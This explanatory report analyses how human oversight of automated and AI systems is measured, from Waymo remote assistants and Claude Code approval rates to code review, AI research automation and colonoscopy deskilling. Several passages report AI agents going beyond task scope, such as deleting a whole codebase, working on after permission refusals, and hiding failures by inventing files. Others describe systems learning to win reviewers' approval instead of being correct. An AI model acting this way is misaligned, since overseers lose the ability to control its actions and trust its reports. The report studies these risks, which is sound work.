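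The car's final check on a remote assistant's input can fail. Staff of Senator Edward J. Markey cite a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The human intervention contributed to the violation.

The senator's report treats this as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It does cast doubt on them, but a car may be less able to reject bad advice when it relies more on the person's judgment. If an agent suggests driving through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, but a car that asks for help because it cannot tell what a sign or signal means has less basis for recognizing a wrong answer.

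The report also raises the questions of whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether delayed images contributed to the wrong answer. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but the report does not establish where this agent worked or what caused the error. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks for agents in the United States, so location alone would not explain the error.

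One incident cannot show how often remote agents give bad advice, but even a very low error rate could matter at Waymo's scale. If agents answered one request on each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips and were wrong once in every 10,000 answers, the cars would receive 40 wrong answers a week. The public does not know how many answers agents give, what share are wrong, or what share of the wrong answers the cars reject.

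## Approvals, edits and interruptions of AI-written work

Robotaxi companies would not disclose how often people step in, but companies that sell AI coding tools have published a good deal about what their users accept, reject and interrupt. These companies can also count more kinds of response, because a user can keep an AI draft, rewrite part of it or stop the program halfway through, while someone reviewing a yes-or-no recommendation can only confirm or override it.

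| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions the person keeps | All suggestions shown |
| Amount of text changed | Words or characters the person alters | The length of the draft |
| Approval rate | Permission prompts the person approves | All prompts shown |
| Plan rejection rate | Plans the person turns down | All plans the agent presents |
| Interruption rate | Stretches of work the person stops partway | All stretches of work |
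| Rate of requests for help | Stretches of work that end with a question from the agent | All stretches of work |

A 3% rejection rate for prompts and a 9% interruption rate do not show which kind of control people use more, because the two rates have different denominators.

### A small edit and a large one

Suppose the benefits office starts using software to draft its letters. Ruth receives a 200-word draft containing the sentence "We will now recover the overpayment." She checks the file and finds that the office caused the overpayment and that its rules let the claimant keep the money, so she changes "now" to "not". Daniel receives a draft with the same mistake. He rewrites 120 words to make the letter friendlier but leaves that sentence unchanged.

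Ruth changed 0.5% of her draft and Daniel changed 60% of his. An office that measured oversight by the amount of text changed would consider Daniel far more involved, although his claimant will receive a polite demand for money she does not owe. The same problem arises with computer code, where changing one symbol can make a script delete new files instead of old ones, while a formatting tool can alter every line without changing what the program does. The office would learn more by recording whether an edit changed the decision, an amount or a deadline.

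Acceptance rates have a different weakness. They record a decision too early. A programmer may accept a suggestion to read it properly, then delete it a minute later. She may also reject one and type nearly the same thing herself.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its maker, Anthropic, published them in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, when Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

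More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and regulators should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, because its product is more convenient to use without such approvals, but that does not make the view wrong. The rise in interruptions with experience is some evidence that experienced users are still watching, since someone who never looked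 at the screen would have little reason to interrupt.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate has other possible explanations, however. An agent that does not wait for permission can do more in a single turn, which gives the user more to object to. If an experienced user's turns were three times as long as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them would mean fewer interruptions per hour of work than a beginner's 5%. A beginner can also stop an unwanted action by refusing permission, while an experienced user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners toward approving each action.

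The study covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy use is unusual, and some of the difference between these most experienced users and beginners may have existed from the start.

Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

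Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions let a person make a decision without first noticing a problem, but like a robotaxi's requests for remote assistance, they don't occur when the software is confidently wrong.

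Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this to mean that its staff gave Claude more autonomy and got better results. That is plausible, but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions covers sessions in general. Staff may also have been giving Claude different work. In separate research on Claude Code use, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. If debugging needs more back-and-forth than other work, such a shift would reduce interventions even if people supervised each kind of task as before.

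All these results come from one company's products, mostly in software development, where people can test the output before relying on it. Claude classified much of the data, including whether tasks succeeded and why people interrupted, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work.

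Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a high approval rate alone cannot show this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default.

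Their reasons were mostly practical. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another said that with a job due in three hours, he would read nothing and just test whether the result worked. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, a pattern known as habituation. The true share may be higher, because the figure is self-reported.

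Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage, so not all of this was carelessness. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline.

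Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help much either. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They point out that a prompt shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a developer may approve an ordinary command to build a program, unaware that a malicious component will read her login keys. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity is low because the prompt doesn't contain the evidence she needs.

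A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what she wants done. Rejecting a plan also rules out a whole approach, while refusing one command may only lead the agent to try another. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

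The high rejection rate therefore suggests that some developers exercise more of their control over the plan than over individual commands. But comparing 39% with 3% exaggerates the difference, because one plan can lead to many commands. If a user rejects each command with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one rejection in 16 commands is also 39%:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

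Over a long task, a user could well be more likely to reject at least one command than to reject the plan. Some plan rejections may also be requests for a small revision, or a change of mind about what to build. Developers probably ask for plans more often when a task is large or unclear, which would make rejection more likely even if they read plans no more carefully than commands.

An agent may also depart from a good plan after the user approves it. In 50 of the 290 reports, the model interpreted the task correctly but went beyond its scope. In one, an agent was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user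 could still accept or reject the changes. This gives the user a second useful point of control, after the work is done but before it takes effect. Holding back changes to files cannot make a leaked password secret again, so the system also asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Automated approval by default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, except for customers who had already chosen another default. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, according to the tool's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the tool goes back to asking for manual approval. Cursor, another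 coding tool, has made a similar system the default for new users, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

To support the change, Anthropic cites an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks, and another AI model graded the harm. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

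Switching to auto mode makes human approval statistics much harder to interpret, whatever it does for safety. Suppose a developer reviews all 1,000 actions her agent proposes in a month and rejects 30. After she switches to auto mode, the classifier allows 960 of the next month's 1,000 actions and refers 40 to her, of which she rejects 20. Her rejection rate has risen from 3% to 50% of the actions she reviews, though she is no more careful than before. As a share of all 1,000 actions, it has fallen to 2%, because ten actions she would have rejected went ahead without her seeing them. A company could accurately report either figure as the human rejection rate.

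The problem existed on a smaller scale before August. By June, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and 43% had rules broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covered only the prompts that still appeared. The rise from 93% may mean that users had become less attentive or that the mix of users and prompts had changed.

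Different companies can also use the same word for opposite events in their statistics. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in Cursor's automated mode lead to at least one interruption, meaning that the tool stopped to involve the user. In Anthropic's February study, an interruption was a user stopping the tool.

### Twice as many pull requests

Developers who let an agent work unsupervised usually have another chance to catch its mistakes. In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers to study a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests.

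By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's labels. The share of pull requests that the company merged barely changed, nor did the share that reversed earlier work. A manager who saw only these two rates might conclude that review was working as before.

It had changed a great deal, though:

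| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total volume tripled, so people were still reviewing more pull requests than before. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the period, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Approvals without comment are ambiguous, as Daniel's clicks were.

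The stable merge rate is not conclusive, because a lenient reviewer merges bad changes too. He and colleagues note in a footnote that it drifted down from 91% to 85%. They consider this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The rate of reversals is better evidence, since bad code that passed review should have led to more of them. He and colleagues take its stability as a sign that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they acknowledge that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of whether the code will be easy to maintain. If the AI's code was good, the company may have lost little by reviewing it less closely, but it would have had less warning if the code had become worse.

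Research on other projects suggests that the decline is not limited to this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that pull requests with traces of AI typically had a lower rate of human review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a relatively small number of prolific contributors may account for much of it, rather than a general tendency to accept AI-written code without human review.

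### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI companies also use human involvement to measure how much of their own research they have automated. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work.

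OpenAI also disclosed how often the agents needed help, but press reports described the figure differently. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that more than half of tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), a Polish article, specifies that this applied to tasks the agents completed successfully. Leaving out failed tasks can make agents seem able to do more alone than they can. Suppose that agents succeed at 60 out of 100 tasks, 25 of them without help. People intervened in 58% of the successes, and the agents completed the other 42% alone, but those make up only 25% of all the tasks.

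OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a later update, avoids this problem by estimating the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour ones. It also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

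These reports present a fall in human intervention as progress, but in a study of oversight it might be a warning. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain errors that take a lot of human effort to correct. If nobody notices such an error, the task may count as an autonomous success. Counting tasks with at least one intervention also gives the same weight to a researcher answering a simple question as to one redoing the analysis.

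Anthropic measures how work is divided between people and AI instead of counting interventions. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development work at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at full autonomy. It based these ratings on internal records such as workplace messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

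The scale describes the supervisor's role but doesn't record what the supervisor does. Anthropic's monitoring figures give a rough idea of how little of this work reaches a person through its formal checks. Software screens every action its research agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. Researchers presumably catch other problems in their daily work, but the number of cases these checks send to a person depends mainly on Anthropic's threshold for escalation.

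## Why intervention rates fall

An intervention rate can fall because the system has improved, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be right that this is why people now help their agents less. It can also fall for at least five other reasons. Reviewers may have stopped looking, the cases may have become easier, or another person or program may be making the corrections. The system may have learned to produce whatever reviewers accept, or the reviewers may have lost the skill to see its errors. An organization cannot tell from the rate alone which of these causes are at work, so it has to ask what else it would observe under each one.

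### Fewer errors or fewer catches

Imagine that the override rate in a benefits office falls from 4% to 2% over a year. At the start, the software was wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers caught 80% of the errors without overriding any correct outputs. Either of two changes would produce the new rate:

| | At the start | The software improves | Reviewers pay less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
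| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all cases | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |

Wrong decisions halve if the software has improved and triple if the reviewers have slackened. An auditor who checked 1,000 confirmed outputs would find about five errors in the first case and about 31 in the second.

The most direct way to show that the software has improved is to run the old and new versions on the same files and compare their outputs with independently established correct answers. Timing can also be evidence, because an update reaches every reviewer on the same day and should lower their override rates together, whereas people rarely lose attention or skill all at once.

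Both changes can happen together, because a system that makes fewer errors gives reviewers less reason to look for them. If the software's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate both halved, the override rate would fall to 1%, but uncaught errors would rise from 1% of cases to 1.5%.

### Complacency and vigilance

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about factories and power plants, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

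It is hard to stay vigilant, that is, to keep watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

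She also objected, as Green later did about government algorithms, that organizations install a machine because it decides better than people do and then ask people to check it. In her view, the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation while doing other work. Forty participants used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

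After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whatever the reliability. Constant reliability and competing tasks therefore both seem to have contributed to the complacency. A developer who does her own work while an agent runs resembles the participants with several tasks more than Ruth does, since reviewing files is most of Ruth's job. But half an hour in a simulator cannot show what happens to Ruth's attention after a year of nearly correct recommendations.

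An office can check its records for signs that reviewers are not paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend longer on more complex actions, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. A reviewer who approves a ten-page file as quickly as a one-page file is probably not reading either. But review times can also fall because reviewers have become more efficient or the screen is easier to read.

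Comparing override rates by time of day provides another check. If the office assigns files at random throughout the day, the software should be wrong about equally often in the morning and the afternoon, so officers who override 4% of recommendations in their first hour and 1% in their last are probably getting tired. This comparison would miss an officer who is equally inattentive all day.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could also use it to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the office measures their reading time can leave files open longer, as Daniel already does by accident.

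### Easier cases

A rate can fall without any change in the system or the people if they start handling easier cases. Consider a fleet of self-driving cars that needs 0.5 interventions per 1,000 motorway miles and 10 per 1,000 city miles. When it drives half its miles on motorways, its overall rate is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.25 interventions per 1,000 miles

When it drives 90% of its miles on motorways, the rate is

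0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45

The company could announce a 72% reduction, although its cars need exactly as much help as before on each type of road.

An analyst can remove this effect through direct standardization, which means calculating the rate for each type of road and combining the rates using the same mix of miles every year. The table uses an even split between motorway and city miles. It also adds a third year, in which the cars improve in cities and the fleet returns to its original mix.

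| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Interventions per 1,000 motorway miles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventions per 1,000 city miles | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Overall rate | 5.25 | 1.45 | 4.25 |
| Rate with a fixed, even mix | 5.25 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

The overall rate improves in the year when the cars did not change and gets worse in the year when they improved. The reweighted rate stays flat in the first case and improves in the second.

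The size of the improvement depends on the mix chosen. With an even split, the rate falls by 19% in the third year. With 90% motorway miles, it would fall by 14%, from 1.45 to 1.25. An analyst should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results.

Reweighting also magnifies chance variation in types of driving that have become rare. If the fleet drove only 20,000 miles in the second year, 2,000 of them would be in cities, with about 20 interventions. With so few interventions, chance alone could easily put the reweighted rate anywhere between about 3.3 and 7.3.

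A more serious limit is that reweighting corrects only for differences that someone recorded. If the company moved its city driving from rush hour to the middle of the night without recording the time of day, the city rate would fall and the cars would seem to have improved. An office that reviews documents can also run last year's version of the software on this year's files. If the old version makes fewer errors on these files than it did on last year's, the files have become easier.

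### Corrections made elsewhere

Reviewers may also intervene less because someone or something else now does it for them. In coding agents, a second AI model now handles some approvals that users used to give, and robotaxi companies have replaced the driver's takeovers with help from remote staff. The number of user approvals or driver takeovers therefore falls even if the system needs as much correction as before.

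In an office that handles 10,000 recommendations a month, officers might override 400 of them. If the office then installs a program that corrects 250 of these errors before an officer sees them, the officers will override only 150. Their override rate will fall from 4% to 1.5%, but 400 recommendations will still need correcting.

The work of correcting errors can also move to a later stage. An officer who knows that a specialist team will check all large payments may leave the errors in those files to the team. If nobody in the office catches an error, the claimant may have to appeal. To detect such shifts, the office needs to follow each case from the software's first output to the final decision and count every change, including those made by other software. A sudden drop in changes at one stage, with a matching rise at another, suggests that the work has moved.

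Bainbridge gave a reason to log automatic corrections even when they work well. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for its effects, so operators may not notice the fault until it is beyond control. If the office's recommendation software deteriorated and the new program corrected the additional errors, the officers' override rate would not change. The officers might learn about the problem only when the software made errors the program could not correct. The new program also needs supervision. Bainbridge thought plants needed automatic alarms because people cannot watch for rare events, but she asked who would notice when the alarms failed.

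### Training on what reviewers accept

When developers train a system on reviewers' decisions, the corrections can improve it, but the system may also learn which errors reviewers do not correct.

For example, software might get the payment amount wrong in 50 out of 1,000 cases and apply the wrong legal rule in another 50. Reviewers catch 45 of the wrong amounts but only five of the wrong rules, because they seldom look up the law. They override no correct outputs. The developers retrain the software on these decisions, and it stops getting amounts wrong but applies the wrong rule as often as before.

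| Per 1,000 outputs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in amounts | 50 | 0 |
| Errors in legal rules | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 50 | 5 |
| Uncaught errors | 50 | 45 |

Overrides fall by 90%, errors by 50% and uncaught errors by only 10%. The catch rate drops from 50% to 10%, although the reviewers work exactly as before. The software has improved, but much less than one would infer from the override rate.

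Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility for AI agents. Developers often train language models on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as evidence of success, but a tired user may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent. If such approvals influence training, the system may start producing confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make it even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without the developers intending it, whenever the approval they can measure differs from the correct action they want.

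Their position paper does not measure this loop in a deployed system, but it cites evidence for some of the steps. In some of the research it cites, users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. In other studies, agents concealed failures, for instance by inventing a file or substituting another source for one they could not open. A system that could predict what its user would not check could hide more of its failures.

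Developers can look for this problem by comparing approvals with an independent measure of correctness. That measure has to come from people with more time or better evidence than the original reviewers, or it may miss the same errors. If approval rises much faster than accuracy, the system is getting better at winning approval. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking an agent's summaries against the log of its actions, and tracking whether its style changes as the user gets tired.

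### Loss of skill

Reviewers may look carefully and still miss errors because they have lost the skill to recognize them. Bainbridge argued that the job of monitoring an automated plant itself causes this loss. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, whereas beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Such skills decline without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than normal.

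Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

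These arguments don't establish how quickly people lose a skill, or whether intermittent use of AI is enough to cause the loss. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor must still find the polyps that the software misses, and if she no longer sees them either, the record will show no disagreement.

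### Colonoscopies without AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software of this kind, and the date of each examination determined whether it was switched on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. Higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

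The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The study was observational and had no control group of doctors who never used the software, so the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the adjustment has the same limit as reweighting the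 fleet's miles, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records of 37% of patients.

When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, which could make AI look more helpful than it is in trials that compare examinations with and without AI. Another possible explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. The busier clinics may also have hurried their examinations, but the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists changes in patients, seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

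Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which sounds more like complacency than a loss of skill.

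van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call it "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the ability to work without AI, and recommend measuring performance with and without it separately. A letter beside theirs, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, is less optimistic. It cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI, and suggests that they wait for the software's marks instead of searching. In their reply to these letters, the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating".

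A Norwegian study has since tested the hypothesis in a different way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

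| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

This is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

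The less experienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years into the study on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed no more than 25 examinations in that phase. The mix of patients also changed to include fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found polyps less often. The two studies give hospitals a reason to keep measuring performance without AI, but they do not establish that using AI makes doctors lose their skill.

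### Data that separate the causes

An organization can distinguish several of these causes by giving its current reviewers a set of old outputs with known errors, including some that reviewers used to catch. If they do as well on the old outputs as reviewers did before but miss more errors in the new ones, the outputs have probably changed more than the reviewers. If they also do worse on the old outputs, the organization can give them a second, similar batch, warn them that it contains errors, and allow plenty of time. Reviewers who had only stopped looking for errors should improve, while those who had lost the skill of finding them would still struggle.

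A warning may also make reviewers override more correct outputs, so the organization has to check their false override rate as well as their catch rate. An improvement after the warning does not prove that reviewers were inattentive before, because they may have noticed errors but felt pressure from managers to agree.

| Cause | What else should change | Data that would separate it from the others |
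|---|---|---|
| The system improves | Outputs contain fewer errors before anyone reviews them | On the same files, the new version makes fewer errors of every kind, including those reviewers seldom catch |
| Reviewers stop looking | Reviewers spend less time on files, open fewer documents and confirm more errors | Reviewers catch many more errors after a warning, without overriding many more correct outputs |
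| Cases become easier | The share of easy cases rises | The rate stays level after reweighting to a fixed mix, and the old version also makes fewer errors on the new files |
| Intervention moves to another person or to software | Corrections increase at an earlier or later stage | The total number of corrections stays level from the first output to the final decision |
| The system learns to produce what reviewers accept | Approval rises faster than independently measured accuracy | The same reviewers still catch errors in old outputs but miss more of those in new ones |
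| Reviewers lose the skill to see errors | Performance without the system declines | Reviewers miss errors in old outputs that they used to catch, even with a warning and enough time |

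## Organizational pressure against deviating from the algorithm

A reviewer can spot an error, know how to correct it and still confirm the output. Ruth's colleague did this when she read a payslip, saw that it contradicted the recommendation and pressed "confirm". She may simply have considered the consequences she would face for an override, although her decision looked like strong automation bias. If her office requires a written justification for each override, sends it to a supervisor and discusses override rates every month, confirming is easier for her, regardless of how it affects the claimant.

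An employer can discourage overrides without removing anyone's power to make them. The EDPS notes that people may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if it later proves correct. In the Polish job centres where counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, counsellors formally kept their authority to make changes, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

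### What an override costs the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Overriding it brings her a personal gain B if she is right, such as credit for catching a mistake, and a loss L if she is wrong, such as a reprimand. Either way, it costs her c in paperwork and delay. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

p·B > (1 − p)·L + c

which is the same as

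p > (L + c) / (B + L)

| Situation | B | L | c | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit and blame, no paperwork | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal credit and blame, with paperwork | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Little credit, no paperwork | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Little credit, with paperwork | 2 | 10 | 4 | Never |

In the last row, the formula gives a threshold of 1.17, which no probability can exceed. Even if the reviewer were certain of the error, she would lose 4 to paperwork and gain 2 by overriding. Overriding cannot leave her better off whenever the loss from paperwork is at least as large as the gain from a correct override.

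The scale is arbitrary. Most reviewers also care about more than their own position. If the reviewer in the last row assigned a value of 8 to sparing a claimant a wrongful refusal, her B would rise to 10 and she would override at 70% again. An office with such rules gets corrections only from reviewers who are willing to accept some trouble to help a claimant they don't know.

B, L and c all measure the difference between overriding and confirming. Blame for confirming a wrong output therefore adds to B, because a correct override avoids it. The EDPS cites researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way organizations let the nearest human absorb the blame when an automated system fails. Such blame may be unfair, but it doesn't push a reviewer toward agreement if she gets it for every bad outcome, whether she confirmed or overrode. It pushes her toward agreement when her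 managers accept "the system recommended it" as an excuse for confirming a wrong output but accept no similar excuse for a wrong override.

To see what paperwork does to the results, suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations and judges the chance of error accurately:

| Her estimate that the recommendation is wrong | Recommendations | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |
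| 60% | 30 | 18 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 0% | 900 | 0 |

With equal credit and blame and no paperwork, she overrides 70 recommendations, 53 of them wrong. After the office introduces the paperwork, she overrides only 40, 35 of them wrong. Wrong final decisions increase from 26 to 32, because she lets 18 more errors through and avoids only 12 overrides of correct recommendations. If she never overrode anything, there would be 62 wrong decisions. A manager who checked only the overrides would see an improvement, because the share that correct an error rises from 76% to 88%.

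### A target for agreement

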